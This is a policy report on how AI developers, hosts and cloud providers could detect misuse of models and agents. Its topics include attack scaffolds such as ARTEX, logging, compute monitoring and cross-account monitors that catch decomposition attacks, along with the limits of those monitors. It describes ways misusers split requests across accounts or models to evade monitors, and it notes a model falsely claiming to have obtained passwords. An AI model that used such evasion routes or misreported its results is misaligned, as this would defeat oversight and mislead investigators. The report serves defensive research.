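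Decoys can capture similar material without such a mistake. Moses (2026), on Amazon's security blog, describes decoy servers that received requests from ARTEX agents between October 3 and November 5, containing the agents' operating memory from attack campaigns. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that these campaigns sought keys for commercial AI models and used stolen ones to pay for further searches. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

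### Watching repositories and leaderboards

Goemans and colleagues suggest that model developers monitor GitHub, research papers, social media and agent benchmarks for new ways to make models more capable. A developer that finds a promising scaffold can test its own models with it and update its safeguards. Monitoring these sources takes little effort and doesn't intrude on anyone, because the information is already public.

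ARTEX shows how much warning this might give. According to Realtid, its developer published it on July 26, and it won a contest run by the Chinese technology company Baidu on September 3, ahead of about 150 teams. The attack on Kookmin Bank began on September 27. Someone who followed such contests would have had more than three weeks' notice of that attack, but the FBI dates the first malicious use to August, before the contest. Watching repositories would have given earlier notice, but it would have required picking ARTEX out from a huge number of irrelevant projects.

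Leaderboards are also hard to interpret. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank when they are tested with different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the rankings scored from 0.151 on one web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on a benchmark for reproducing research. A developer whose model scores poorly with one scaffold can't assume it will score poorly with another. Private frameworks, such as one that Google believes a China-linked group is building for espionage, may never appear on a leaderboard.

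Finding a dangerous scaffold doesn't allow anyone to recall the copies already made. Autumn-27 took ARTEX down in October, but modified copies and a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, remained available. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought the CyberStrikeAI framework in late September and withdrew the public version about two months later because attackers were using it. By then GitHub users had made more than 1,300 copies (forks). Withdrawal still ends official updates and may slow down newcomers.

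### Tool-call logs and agent identifiers

A tool-call log records each action an agent requests and the result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping all of an agent's inputs and outputs, separately for each component, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers. The companies that develop or deploy the agent would store complete logs for a default period and keep them longer if an investigation required it. They could publish redacted versions and give investigators fuller ones.

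In the museum example, such a log would show every page that the scaffold fetched and which model read it, which would fill most of the gaps in the hosts' records. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents, unlike human workers, can produce detailed records automatically, but that a model's written reasoning may not match what it does. The log therefore has to include the tool results. In the November 2025 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so an investigator who read only its notes would have overestimated the damage.

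The person running the scaffold controls the log. PentAGI's logging tools are optional. PentestGPT, another open-source testing agent, sends its makers anonymous data by default, including the type of target, the tools it ran and whether it finished, but not passwords or the output of commands. Users can turn this reporting off with one setting, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026). Honest testers have good reasons to turn it off, since clients may not want a third party to know about a test, and criminals will turn it off too. Logs are much more useful when a company runs the agent as a service, because its customers can't delete them.

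*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that would show websites and other services whether they are dealing with an agent and, if so, which one. Unlike a watermark on text or an image, an identifier would also cover an agent's use of outside tools and services. If the volunteer's scaffold had an identifier, a museum could report a fault to whoever was responsible for the agent without needing her name.

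Someone misusing an agent can leave out its identifier, so identifiers help only where services require them. A bank could refuse to let an agent open an account unless a company that knew the user vouched for the agent. This could make automated fraud harder, though a criminal could try to pass the agent off as a person. It would do little against intrusions, because someone who exploits a flaw in the bank's software can bypass the check. Identifiers that worked everywhere could also let companies or governments track a person's activity across services, and the proposal discusses the risks to privacy and the concentration of power.

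### Duties on the makers of capable agents

System governance requires a way to identify unusually capable agents. A regulator could run the same model in a standard scaffold and in the new agent, then compare the results. But the comparison would depend heavily on which scaffold the regulator chose as the standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding agent would look like a large advance over the general-purpose scaffold that scored 34%, but might look ordinary beside another coding agent. The regulator would also have to repeat the test as models improved, since an agent's advantage with one model may disappear with the next.

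Regulatory duties would work best for companies that run agents for paying customers, because these companies know who pays them, can keep logs, and can suspend customers themselves. A regulator could require them to test their agents for dangerous abilities before launch and to offer the riskiest functions only to customers they have checked.

Someone who publishes free software under a pseudonym is much harder to reach. The Standard's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* reports that the developer, Autumn-27, described ARTEX as intended to help organisations test their security, opposed illegal use, and accepted no responsibility for it. A duty to test software before publishing it might have influenced a cooperative author, but it could not have controlled copies made by others, and authors can publish from countries without such a duty. Goemans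 and colleagues acknowledge that even identifying the relevant makers would be difficult.

### The same tools in honest hands

Most scaffolding has nothing to do with security, and even the tools that attackers use have many legitimate users. VXControl's *PentAGI* page says the project is for security professionals, researchers and enthusiasts. In Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting tools are getting uncomfortably good* (2026), a reviewer tried three other tools in a lab. One bypassed a login, extracted data and supplied screenshots as proof, and a full run on a medium-sized app cost about $8–10. A small company that can't afford a human tester could use such a tool to find serious flaws before criminals do.

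Counts of exposed software are therefore weak evidence of crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 ARTEX control panels open to the public internet. About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured machines, leaving roughly 815 that looked distinct. Censys also found other software it classes as a threat on 155 of the 1,465, but some of that software, such as Cobalt Strike, is also common in authorised testing. IBTimes UK notes that the number of exposed panels does not show how many people were using them for crime.

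An authorised security test and an attack can produce the same requests, so the host needs to know whether the network's owner agreed to be tested. The host can't learn this from the scaffold, and the November 2025 attackers lied about it. Vetting customers, as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does, doesn't establish that each of a customer's targets has agreed to a test.

A company that runs a testing agent as a service can also check that the customer controls the target website. It could ask the customer to place a particular file on the site before the agent starts, which someone without control of the site normally can't do. This would take an honest customer a few minutes and stop many attacks through that service. Anyone running an open-source agent on their own computer could delete the check, so when a host recognises such an agent in its traffic, it should ask the user for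 evidence of authorisation before deciding whether to ban the account. It could pause the riskiest requests while it waits.

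## What can cloud and compute providers see?

A model has to run on computers, wherever its weights came from and whoever wrote the scaffolding around it. Those computers often belong to a compute provider, a company that rents out computing power and may notice what its customers do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes using compute providers as intermediaries between governments and AI firms, much as governments rely on banks to check customers and report suspicious payments. Providers would protect their customers' models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off those who break the rules.

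Heim and colleagues wanted governments to know when a company used tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, and they deliberately left small customers alone. Most misusers are small customers by this standard, because they run models that already exist, and even a model as large as Kimi K3 needs only a handful of chips to run. Methods that reliably detect a huge training run may therefore be little help in finding misuse.

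### Hosted, rented and private machines

A company that hosts open-weight models didn't train them, but it can still read its customers' requests and the models' answers, just as Anthropic can with Claude. A company that rents out bare hardware gives the customer control of a machine. The customer installs a model and sends requests directly to it, so the provider can tell that the machine is busy but normally not what it is doing. People who own their hardware can run a model without using either kind of company.

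| Service | What the operator knows about the customer | Can it read requests and answers? | What it knows about the computing | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted open-weight model | Account, payment and network address | Yes, unless its contract or technology prevents it | Tokens used by each account | A single request or the whole account |
| Rented hardware | Account, payment and network address | Normally no | Chips, hours, power and network traffic | The rental |
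| Privately owned machine | Nothing, because the user is the operator | Only the user can | Outsiders may know the building's electricity use | Nothing from outside |

If a local history society rents eight chips for a weekend to transcribe 30,000 parish records, and a criminal rents eight to search a popular program for security flaws, the provider's records may show the same 48 hours of heavy use for both. If they used a hosted model instead, the host could tell them apart, because one would send pages of baptisms and the other would send source code. If they used their own machines, the only outside record might be an electricity bill.

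Hosting an open-weight model restores much of the visibility that is lost when people download it, but banning a user achieves less than it does with a closed model. Someone banned by one host of GLM-5.3 may find the same model at another host that afternoon, while Claude is unavailable to anyone banned from every service that offers it.

There is little evidence about what hosts of open-weight models look for. Ansari reviewed documentation from AWS and Google, which host both open-weight and closed models. AWS sells an add-on content filter, Bedrock Guardrails, that customers configure. Google lets customers set blocking thresholds for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, but customers cannot adjust its filter for child sexual abuse material. Adjustable filters help an honest app maker control its users, but a customer who intends harm can choose the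 weakest settings. Specialist hosts, which mainly serve open-weight models, set their own policies, and Ansari's evidence does not cover them.

### Identity checks and billing records

Compute providers already collect names, addresses, payment details, network addresses and sometimes identity documents. Customers can fake much of this. Billing records are more reliable, because a customer can't use a chip that the provider hasn't allocated. Heim and colleagues consider these records difficult or impossible for customers to alter.

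These records are most useful after an attack. If a victim's logs contain the address of a rented server, the provider can look up which account was renting it at the time. The name on the account may be false, but the payment method may lead to other accounts. This works whichever AI model the attacker used, or if they used none. The lookup often fails when the server was rented through a reseller. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* notes that foreign resellers of American cloud services generally don't track who their customers are.

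Before an attack, providers can infer very little about a customer's intent from the same records. Heim and colleagues suggest that they adopt the "enhanced due diligence" used by banks, which can involve commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns a customer. That is reasonable for a company renting ten thousand chips but clearly excessive for a small weekend project.

Providers could also count each customer's chip-hours and check those who approach a limit, without looking at their data. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a companion to the review of hosted models, points out that a customer can divide the work among several providers, each of which has records only of its own part. The weekend rental used only 384 chip-hours, and a limit low enough to catch it would also catch many students and start-ups.

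### Patterns of computation

A provider can measure how its hardware behaves even when it can't read a customer's data. The six commercial providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed often already collected figures such as network traffic and chip utilisation to improve their services. A classifier can learn which patterns in such measurements go with which kind of work. Researchers trained classifiers on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre, and the classifiers distinguished AI workloads built on ten model designs with 95% accuracy.

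That result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. At that accuracy, a provider with 10,000 jobs a week would still mislabel 500 of them. Ansari found no systematic tests of how well such classifiers work when customers disguise their jobs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that classifying work by outside measurements such as power use would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to hide that work. Even a perfect classifier of this type would identify only the kind of computation, so it couldn't distinguish the history society from the criminal if both ran the same model in the same way.

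Goemans and colleagues suggest that a sudden jump in a customer's usage could be a warning, because some harmful tasks, such as searching code for vulnerabilities, go better when the model makes a very large number of attempts. They doubt that such jumps would stand out for long, since ordinary customers also run models for hours at a time and do so more as agents improve.

Privately owned machines are even harder to monitor. Outsiders can estimate a large data centre's activity from its electricity use or heat, but they can't distinguish training a model from simulating the climate without other evidence. Ansari found no published error rates for detecting training this way. A handful of chips in an office would be even harder to notice. Chips could instead contain tamper-resistant meters that count the operations they perform, though the meters wouldn't record what the computation was for.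 One estimate is that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing seals off part of a machine, called a trusted execution environment, so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. This can hide misuse from a cloud provider. But the hardware can also sign a statement of exactly which software is running there, and outsiders can check the signature, so customers can prove something about their work without revealing their data.

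A provider could rent machines only to people running a model from an approved list, and check that the model's weights match the original's. A model with its refusals edited out would fail the check, but so would a version that a history society had fine-tuned to read old handwriting. The provider would have to forbid private fine-tuning or accept models it knew nothing about. The check also wouldn't stop anyone from misusing an approved model.

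A provider of rented hardware could also put an automated monitor inside the sealed area to read requests and send out only alerts. This could give the provider some of a host's visibility without exposing the data to its staff. Goemans and colleagues think that monitoring content on rented hardware might require further advances in confidential computing, and they question whether it would be legally and commercially viable at the necessary scale. Customers would also have to accept the provider's software on machines they now control, and a misuser could rent from a company that didn't require it.

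Parts of this technology are already on sale. Google offers confidential virtual machines, and Nvidia supports confidential computing on its H100 and B200 chips. But Ansari found that none of four large AI vendors offered it through their model APIs. Adding it could take two or three years. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. A criminal who rents a chip remotely has fewer ways to attack it than a government that owns the data centre, so the protection may be good enough for much ordinary misuse before it is good enough for treaties.

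### Combining weak signals

Since each method is weak, Goemans and colleagues propose combining them before anyone opens a customer's logs. An automated classifier would look for signs of dangerous content, and a separate system for unusual jumps in computing. If both flagged the same customer, and the activity didn't fit the legitimate work of a customer with a verified identity, the provider could justify inspecting the relevant logs.

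Requiring two warnings before opening a customer's logs can protect privacy much better than requiring one. For example, a host might have 100,000 customers, 20 of them misusers. Its content classifier might flag 1% of the honest customers and 12 of the misusers, and its usage monitor might flag 2% of the honest customers and half of the misusers. If the host opened logs whenever the classifier raised a flag, it would read about 1,000 honest customers' logs and find 12 misusers. If it waited for both warnings, and they were independent, it would read about 20 honest customers' logs and find six misusers. Waiting for both would therefore expose one-fiftieth as many honest customers but miss half of the misusers the classifier alone would have found.

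The two warnings would often appear together for innocent reasons. For example, a security company testing a client's software sends alarming content and uses a lot of computing power. Checking the company's identity and purpose in advance would prevent many of these false alarms, but it would also make its account more valuable to a thief.

The proposal suits hosts much better than companies that rent out hardware, which normally have no content to classify and could monitor only customers' identity and usage. Goemans and colleagues say nobody has yet studied in depth whether monitoring by cloud companies is technically, legally and commercially feasible. They expect obstacles including privacy contracts, the cost of inspecting content, and the need for rival companies to coordinate.

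### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

The most detailed attempt to judge feasibility is the taxonomy of twenty mechanisms in Ansari's *Beyond Training*. Six monitor activity, for example by counting tokens or tracing requests to an account. Seven verify that records are true, and seven restrict what people can do. Ansari rates each on a four-point scale:

| Readiness | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
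| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs integrating or scaling up, in roughly two to three years | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Key components are missing and may take roughly five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | An academic idea that nobody has put into production | 1 |

A mechanism is "deployable" if companies can already sell it or switch it on, whether or not it stops misuse. To assess how well each mechanism stops misuse, Ansari rates it as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against twelve possible adversaries. These combine three levels of capability (low, medium and high) with four roles: the model's developer, the deployer that runs it for others, an ordinary user, and someone who fine-tunes it or builds scaffolding around it. All four vendors in the study offer output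 filtering, for example, but Ansari rates it adequate against only two of the twelve adversaries, the low-capability user and the low-capability deployer.

The number of adequate mechanisms falls quickly as users and deployers become more capable:

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Deployer | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

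Seventeen of the 20 mechanisms are inadequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The other three offer partial protection: trusted execution environments, cryptographic signatures on a model's tool calls, and limits on how much each account can use. This result follows almost directly from the setup, because nearly all the mechanisms run on a provider's platform and a state can run models on its own. The finding is still useful to a regulator because it means rules for commercial clouds can't be the main defence against governments.

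The results for users are more encouraging when it comes to everyday misuse. If a regulator required filtering, usage limits and isolated environments for running tools, these measures would probably work against many casual misusers of mainstream services.

The exact counts deserve less weight than the pattern because Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second person then rated a random sample of seven mechanisms for readiness. The two agreed on five and differed by one point on the others, with the second rater more cautious both times. Their agreement scored 0.74, usually considered substantial, on a standard measure that penalises large disagreements more heavily, but only 0.53 on a version that treats all disagreements alike. The check covered only readiness, so the ratings of how well the mechanisms resist adversaries rest on Ansari's judgement.

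The evidence also comes from only four vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, AWS). Ansari treats models on private machines as a limit on the ratings and doesn't score them separately. The taxonomy is therefore least informative about the deployments that are already hardest to see. For instance, some networks split a single request among machines owned by many different people, possibly leaving no operator with the whole request.

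### American rules on knowing the customer

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed in January 2024 by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Mondaq, the proposal also included a power to restrict dealings with hackers and the countries they operate from, and a duty to report foreigners who used American clouds to train large AI models. It drew on two presidential orders, one of which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a policy database entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Its status since then is unclear.

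A separate export rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says it requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or other listed countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

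Chip suppliers have to ask foreign data centres whether they serve such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule as presuming that a supplier knows of a violation if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, similarly requires recipients of chips sold to China to screen their own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

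These checks concern a company's nationality and ownership, so a fraud gang registered in a permitted country would pass. Eight H100s are only about 1% of the new threshold. However, the threshold applies to the total that all restricted companies receive. A data centre with 94 Chinese customers, each renting eight H100s, would exceed it, so its owner has a reason to check small customers too. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together, so the owner can't avoid the threshold just by spreading customers over several sites.

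The rule may change: the government is accepting comments until January 18, 2027, and WilmerHale questions whether the government has the legal authority for all of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its powers that has not become law.

### Privacy and borders

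In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the American technology think tank ITIF objected that the 2024 proposal would create new privacy risks by requiring customers to hand over sensitive material, such as scans of identity documents. ITIF also said it was unclear whether this would help stop attacks. Goemans and colleagues cite ITIF when they report that critics consider identity checks for cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules. One think tank's submission is weak support for such a broad claim, and banks check identities under the same privacy laws. ITIF's doubt about usefulness is more serious, since a well-prepared attacker can use a stolen identity or a front company.

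Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme would affect only a few large companies, and that privacy law protects companies' data less strictly than individuals' data. This is a good answer for training runs but not for misuse, because a threshold high enough to exempt small customers would also exempt most misusers. Small providers would also bear the cost of checks. Most members of the i2Coalition, an industry group, are small or medium-sized businesses (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). A provider could make checks less intrusive by asking for documents only after several warnings, but a misuser could then move to another provider.

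Reading requests is more intrusive than checking identities. Ansari compares it to surveillance of communications and says it is unclear how far existing privacy laws allow it. Laws in several places already require compute providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material, which gives some inspection a legal basis. Unlike that material, which is illegal in itself, a request to find a flaw in a program is often legal.

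National rules also stop at borders. ITIF expected the 2024 proposal to make American clouds less competitive, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that customers could move to countries with less oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. A user in one country can send a request to a company based in a second, which runs the model in a third. Each government may have a claim to regulate the request, or a reason to leave regulation to the others.

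Ansari sees an advantage in this arrangement because any country can set conditions for companies that serve its residents, while few have the data centres to train frontier models. A country could require these companies to keep certain records and answer police requests. It would have much less influence over a host that does no business there, and a misuser needs only one such host.

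## Who sees an operation that uses several models or accounts?

A misuser can also run an operation through several hosts at once, or through several accounts with one host. Each part may then look harmless, and the records that would reveal the whole operation are with different companies or under different names.

### What OpenAI could and could not see

In October 2025, OpenAI described a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and debug malware. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. The users also asked how to automate more of this work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could read those questions, but it couldn't tell whether the group went ahead or, if so, which model it used.

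The same report covers "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK. Its operators used ChatGPT to write video scripts and then prompts describing each scene, apparently for another company's video generator. OpenAI had the prompts and found the finished videos on TikTok, but it couldn't identify the service that made them. That service presumably saw only requests for short news clips.

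In a third case, OpenAI linked two operations through a public report. Anthropic had described an influence operation it had stopped, and OpenAI recognised the group behind it as the one that ran "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. By then, both companies had already dealt with their own part.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, mostly on posts with almost no engagement.

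The user's other reports claimed that police teams had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. It also couldn't check claims about false complaints against dissidents' accounts, because only the social media companies have those records. OpenAI learned about the campaign's progress only because the user used ChatGPT for editing.

### Judging a history of requests

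A stateful defence judges a history of requests together instead of one request at a time. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for such defences. It assumes that the attacker has a weak model without safeguards and can also query a stronger model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker sends the strong model only requests that look harmless, and uses the weak model to combine the answers. The defender runs the strong model and can link all the requests from one account.

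Existing test questions didn't suit this purpose. Two Claude models refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in one leading set about dangerous knowledge. Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from that set to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates met these criteria, leaving 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

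GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. The indirect approach raised this to 50.6%, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. The gains were generally smaller for cybersecurity.

The researchers compared defences by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that judged one request at a time, scored 0.60, or 0.76 after training on examples of the attack. A defence that read only a user's latest requests worked well when many of them were harmful, but poorly when few were.

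The best defence kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a model read them together. This raised the trained Llama Guard's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised that of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms still rose sharply when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's activity. The test was harder than ordinary traffic in one respect, because the harmless requests also came from questions about hazardous subjects.

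These results assume that the attacker uses one account. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts costs money and may itself leave traces. *Magnet* (2026), a later study of misuse spread over separate sessions, also tracks a single user ID and leaves the case of attackers who use several accounts to future work.

### Looking across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that compares requests from different accounts. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any user. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. These reviews are rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

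The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations and compared their monitor with one that judged each conversation separately:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.47% |
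| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests, so the attacker may have received some help first. The refusal rates are also too high for a large service. At 1.47%, a host with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse 14,700 of them. Real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless share grew.

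Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, and the team used their findings to improve it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried variants of the same prompt from different accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor helps catch distributed misuse but does not solve the problem.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what any monitor of this kind can do. Suppose a newspaper's prize crossword allows each entrant to ask an AI model about one clue, and three accounts each ask about a different clue. The accounts could belong to three honest entrants or to one cheat, and the model host's logs could be identical in both cases. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the logs don't show who ends up with the answers.

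The effectiveness of a defence therefore depends on how honest users behave. Sun and colleagues imagined a defender that knew exactly what help each answer provided. If honest users kept using recognisable accounts while the attacker used new ones, the defender could stop every attack by refusing about 0.8% of harmless requests for the same kinds of help. If honest users also used new accounts, it had to refuse 17.5%. Even when honest users were recognisable, attacks succeeded 37% of the time if the attacker could try each step twice, and 92% with sixteen tries.

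They also tested ten policies, including a version of the clustering monitor, on 91 simulated tasks. No policy reliably stopped attacks while refusing at most 1% of harmless requests for similar help and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

The two studies are compatible because they used different harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues mixed attacks with ordinary coding and web conversations, so an attack could stand out by its subject. Sun and colleagues added innocent people who wanted the same help as the attacker. Cross-account monitors should therefore work best when few honest users make similar requests. Sun and colleagues constructed their harmless requests, so their study can't show how common this overlap is on a real service. They propose using evidence from outside the conversation, such as payment details, a verified identity or the outcome of the work.

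### Linking accounts within one provider

Companies can look for that evidence in their own records, exchange it with each other, or send it to a public body:

| Approach | Who supplies the evidence | What it could connect | Who can act on a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking accounts | One provider | Several accounts on the same service | The provider, at once |
| Exchanging indicators | Several providers | One group's use of rival models | Each provider, on its own service |
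| Public exchange | Developers, clouds and victims | Use of a model and the resulting attack | Members and the authorities, once alerted |

OpenAI already links accounts. In one group of Korean-language accounts, each account focused on a single technical job, and many were active in the same narrow periods. In the Chinese phishing case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI could make that connection because outside security companies had studied the phishing. Anthropic uses similar methods to link accounts in coordinated distillation campaigns.

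Linking accounts within one provider raises few competition problems because rivals exchange no information. It is also the least intrusive of the three approaches, though the provider still compares each customer's conversations with those of unrelated customers. It works less well for customers with zero data retention.

Linking unrelated accounts by mistake is a bigger problem. Thirty students taking the same security course might send similar requests at the same time from the same university network address. A provider that took this as proof of a single operation would ban all of them. A shared payment card is better evidence that accounts belong together, and a verified identity is better still. But requiring identification from everyone would drive away some customers and exclude people without suitable documents, so companies have a commercial reason to keep sign-up easy.

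### Exchanging indicators between providers

An indicator is a detail, such as an email address, a network address or a piece of malware, that another company can search for in its own records. OpenAI reports that it shared indicators with industry partners after banning the phishing group and others, but it does not report what the partners found. It could share indicators without sending anyone's full conversations.

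The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a more formal arrangement. In March 2025, the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, which include profiling attackers and detecting misuse.

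This scope suits a new jailbreak better than a fraud gang, because someone who uses an ordinary account to translate scam messages doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, but doesn't say whether this led them to any operation that used several companies' models. Membership also limits what sharing can achieve. OpenAI would have needed help from DeepSeek, which is not a member, to follow the phishing group's interest in DeepSeek. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

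The Forum warns that information sharing soon breaks down if companies fear fines, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), its director asked Congress to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government. Warning a rival about a phisher's email address seems unlikely to harm competition. An agreement among the largest AI companies to refuse the same customers could be harder to defend, so each company should decide for itself whether to ban someone.

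The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies some legal protection when they share technical signs of cyberattacks, but it is less clear that a customer's prompts would qualify. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026) reported in November that the law was close to expiring.

Privacy law matters too, because many useful indicators are personal data. The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that defenders use email and network addresses to identify possible attackers and to check whether an attack is real. A company could share only the indicators another company needs and delete them after a fixed period.

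Sharing indicators can also spread one company's mistakes. If Anthropic had told its rivals about the 42,000 bans it later reversed, some innocent people might have lost access to several services at once. A company that receives an indicator should treat it as a reason to check its own records, and the sender should withdraw the indicator if an appeal succeeds.

### A public exchange

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on threat intelligence, proposes that governments set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. It would collect and compare signals about AI-driven attacks from model providers, cloud platforms and other companies that run infrastructure for agents. It would be based on the Global Signal Exchange, which pools signals about online scams. The essay argues that, without such a body, companies share their findings only when it suits them.

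Victims' forensic evidence would make such an exchange much more useful. Google already internally compares Gemini's logs with what its researchers learn from real attacks. A public exchange could let a developer without its own incident-response business do the same. But the essay doesn't settle whether companies would have to take part, what data they would send or who could see it.

The US government's existing channels serve a different purpose. Many developers have voluntary arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Meserole. In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that brings AI companies together with banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It could help a bank patch a program, but it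 isn't designed to tell an AI company that a group banned by that company has moved to another. Participation is voluntary, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the questions for companies considering whether to join.

Reporting by victims is less developed. According to EconoTimes, a US task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which works with such companies, is not on the White House's AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the agency's absence could make cooperation harder.

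An industry proposal comes closer to covering the whole chain. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a plan from more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The plan calls for developers, cloud companies, toolmakers and infrastructure operators to take part, and would require them to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records. But it mainly addresses agents that fail or go wrong, and a criminal's agent may be working as intended.

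Meserole opposes building institutions from scratch because members of existing channels already trust each other. This is a good reason to start with those channels for jailbreaks and software flaws. It is less convincing for operations that cross several services, since the Forum's agreement covers only six companies and Gold Eagle handles a different problem. Governments could add misuse signals to an existing body, but they would still have to decide who must contribute and what protection contributors get.

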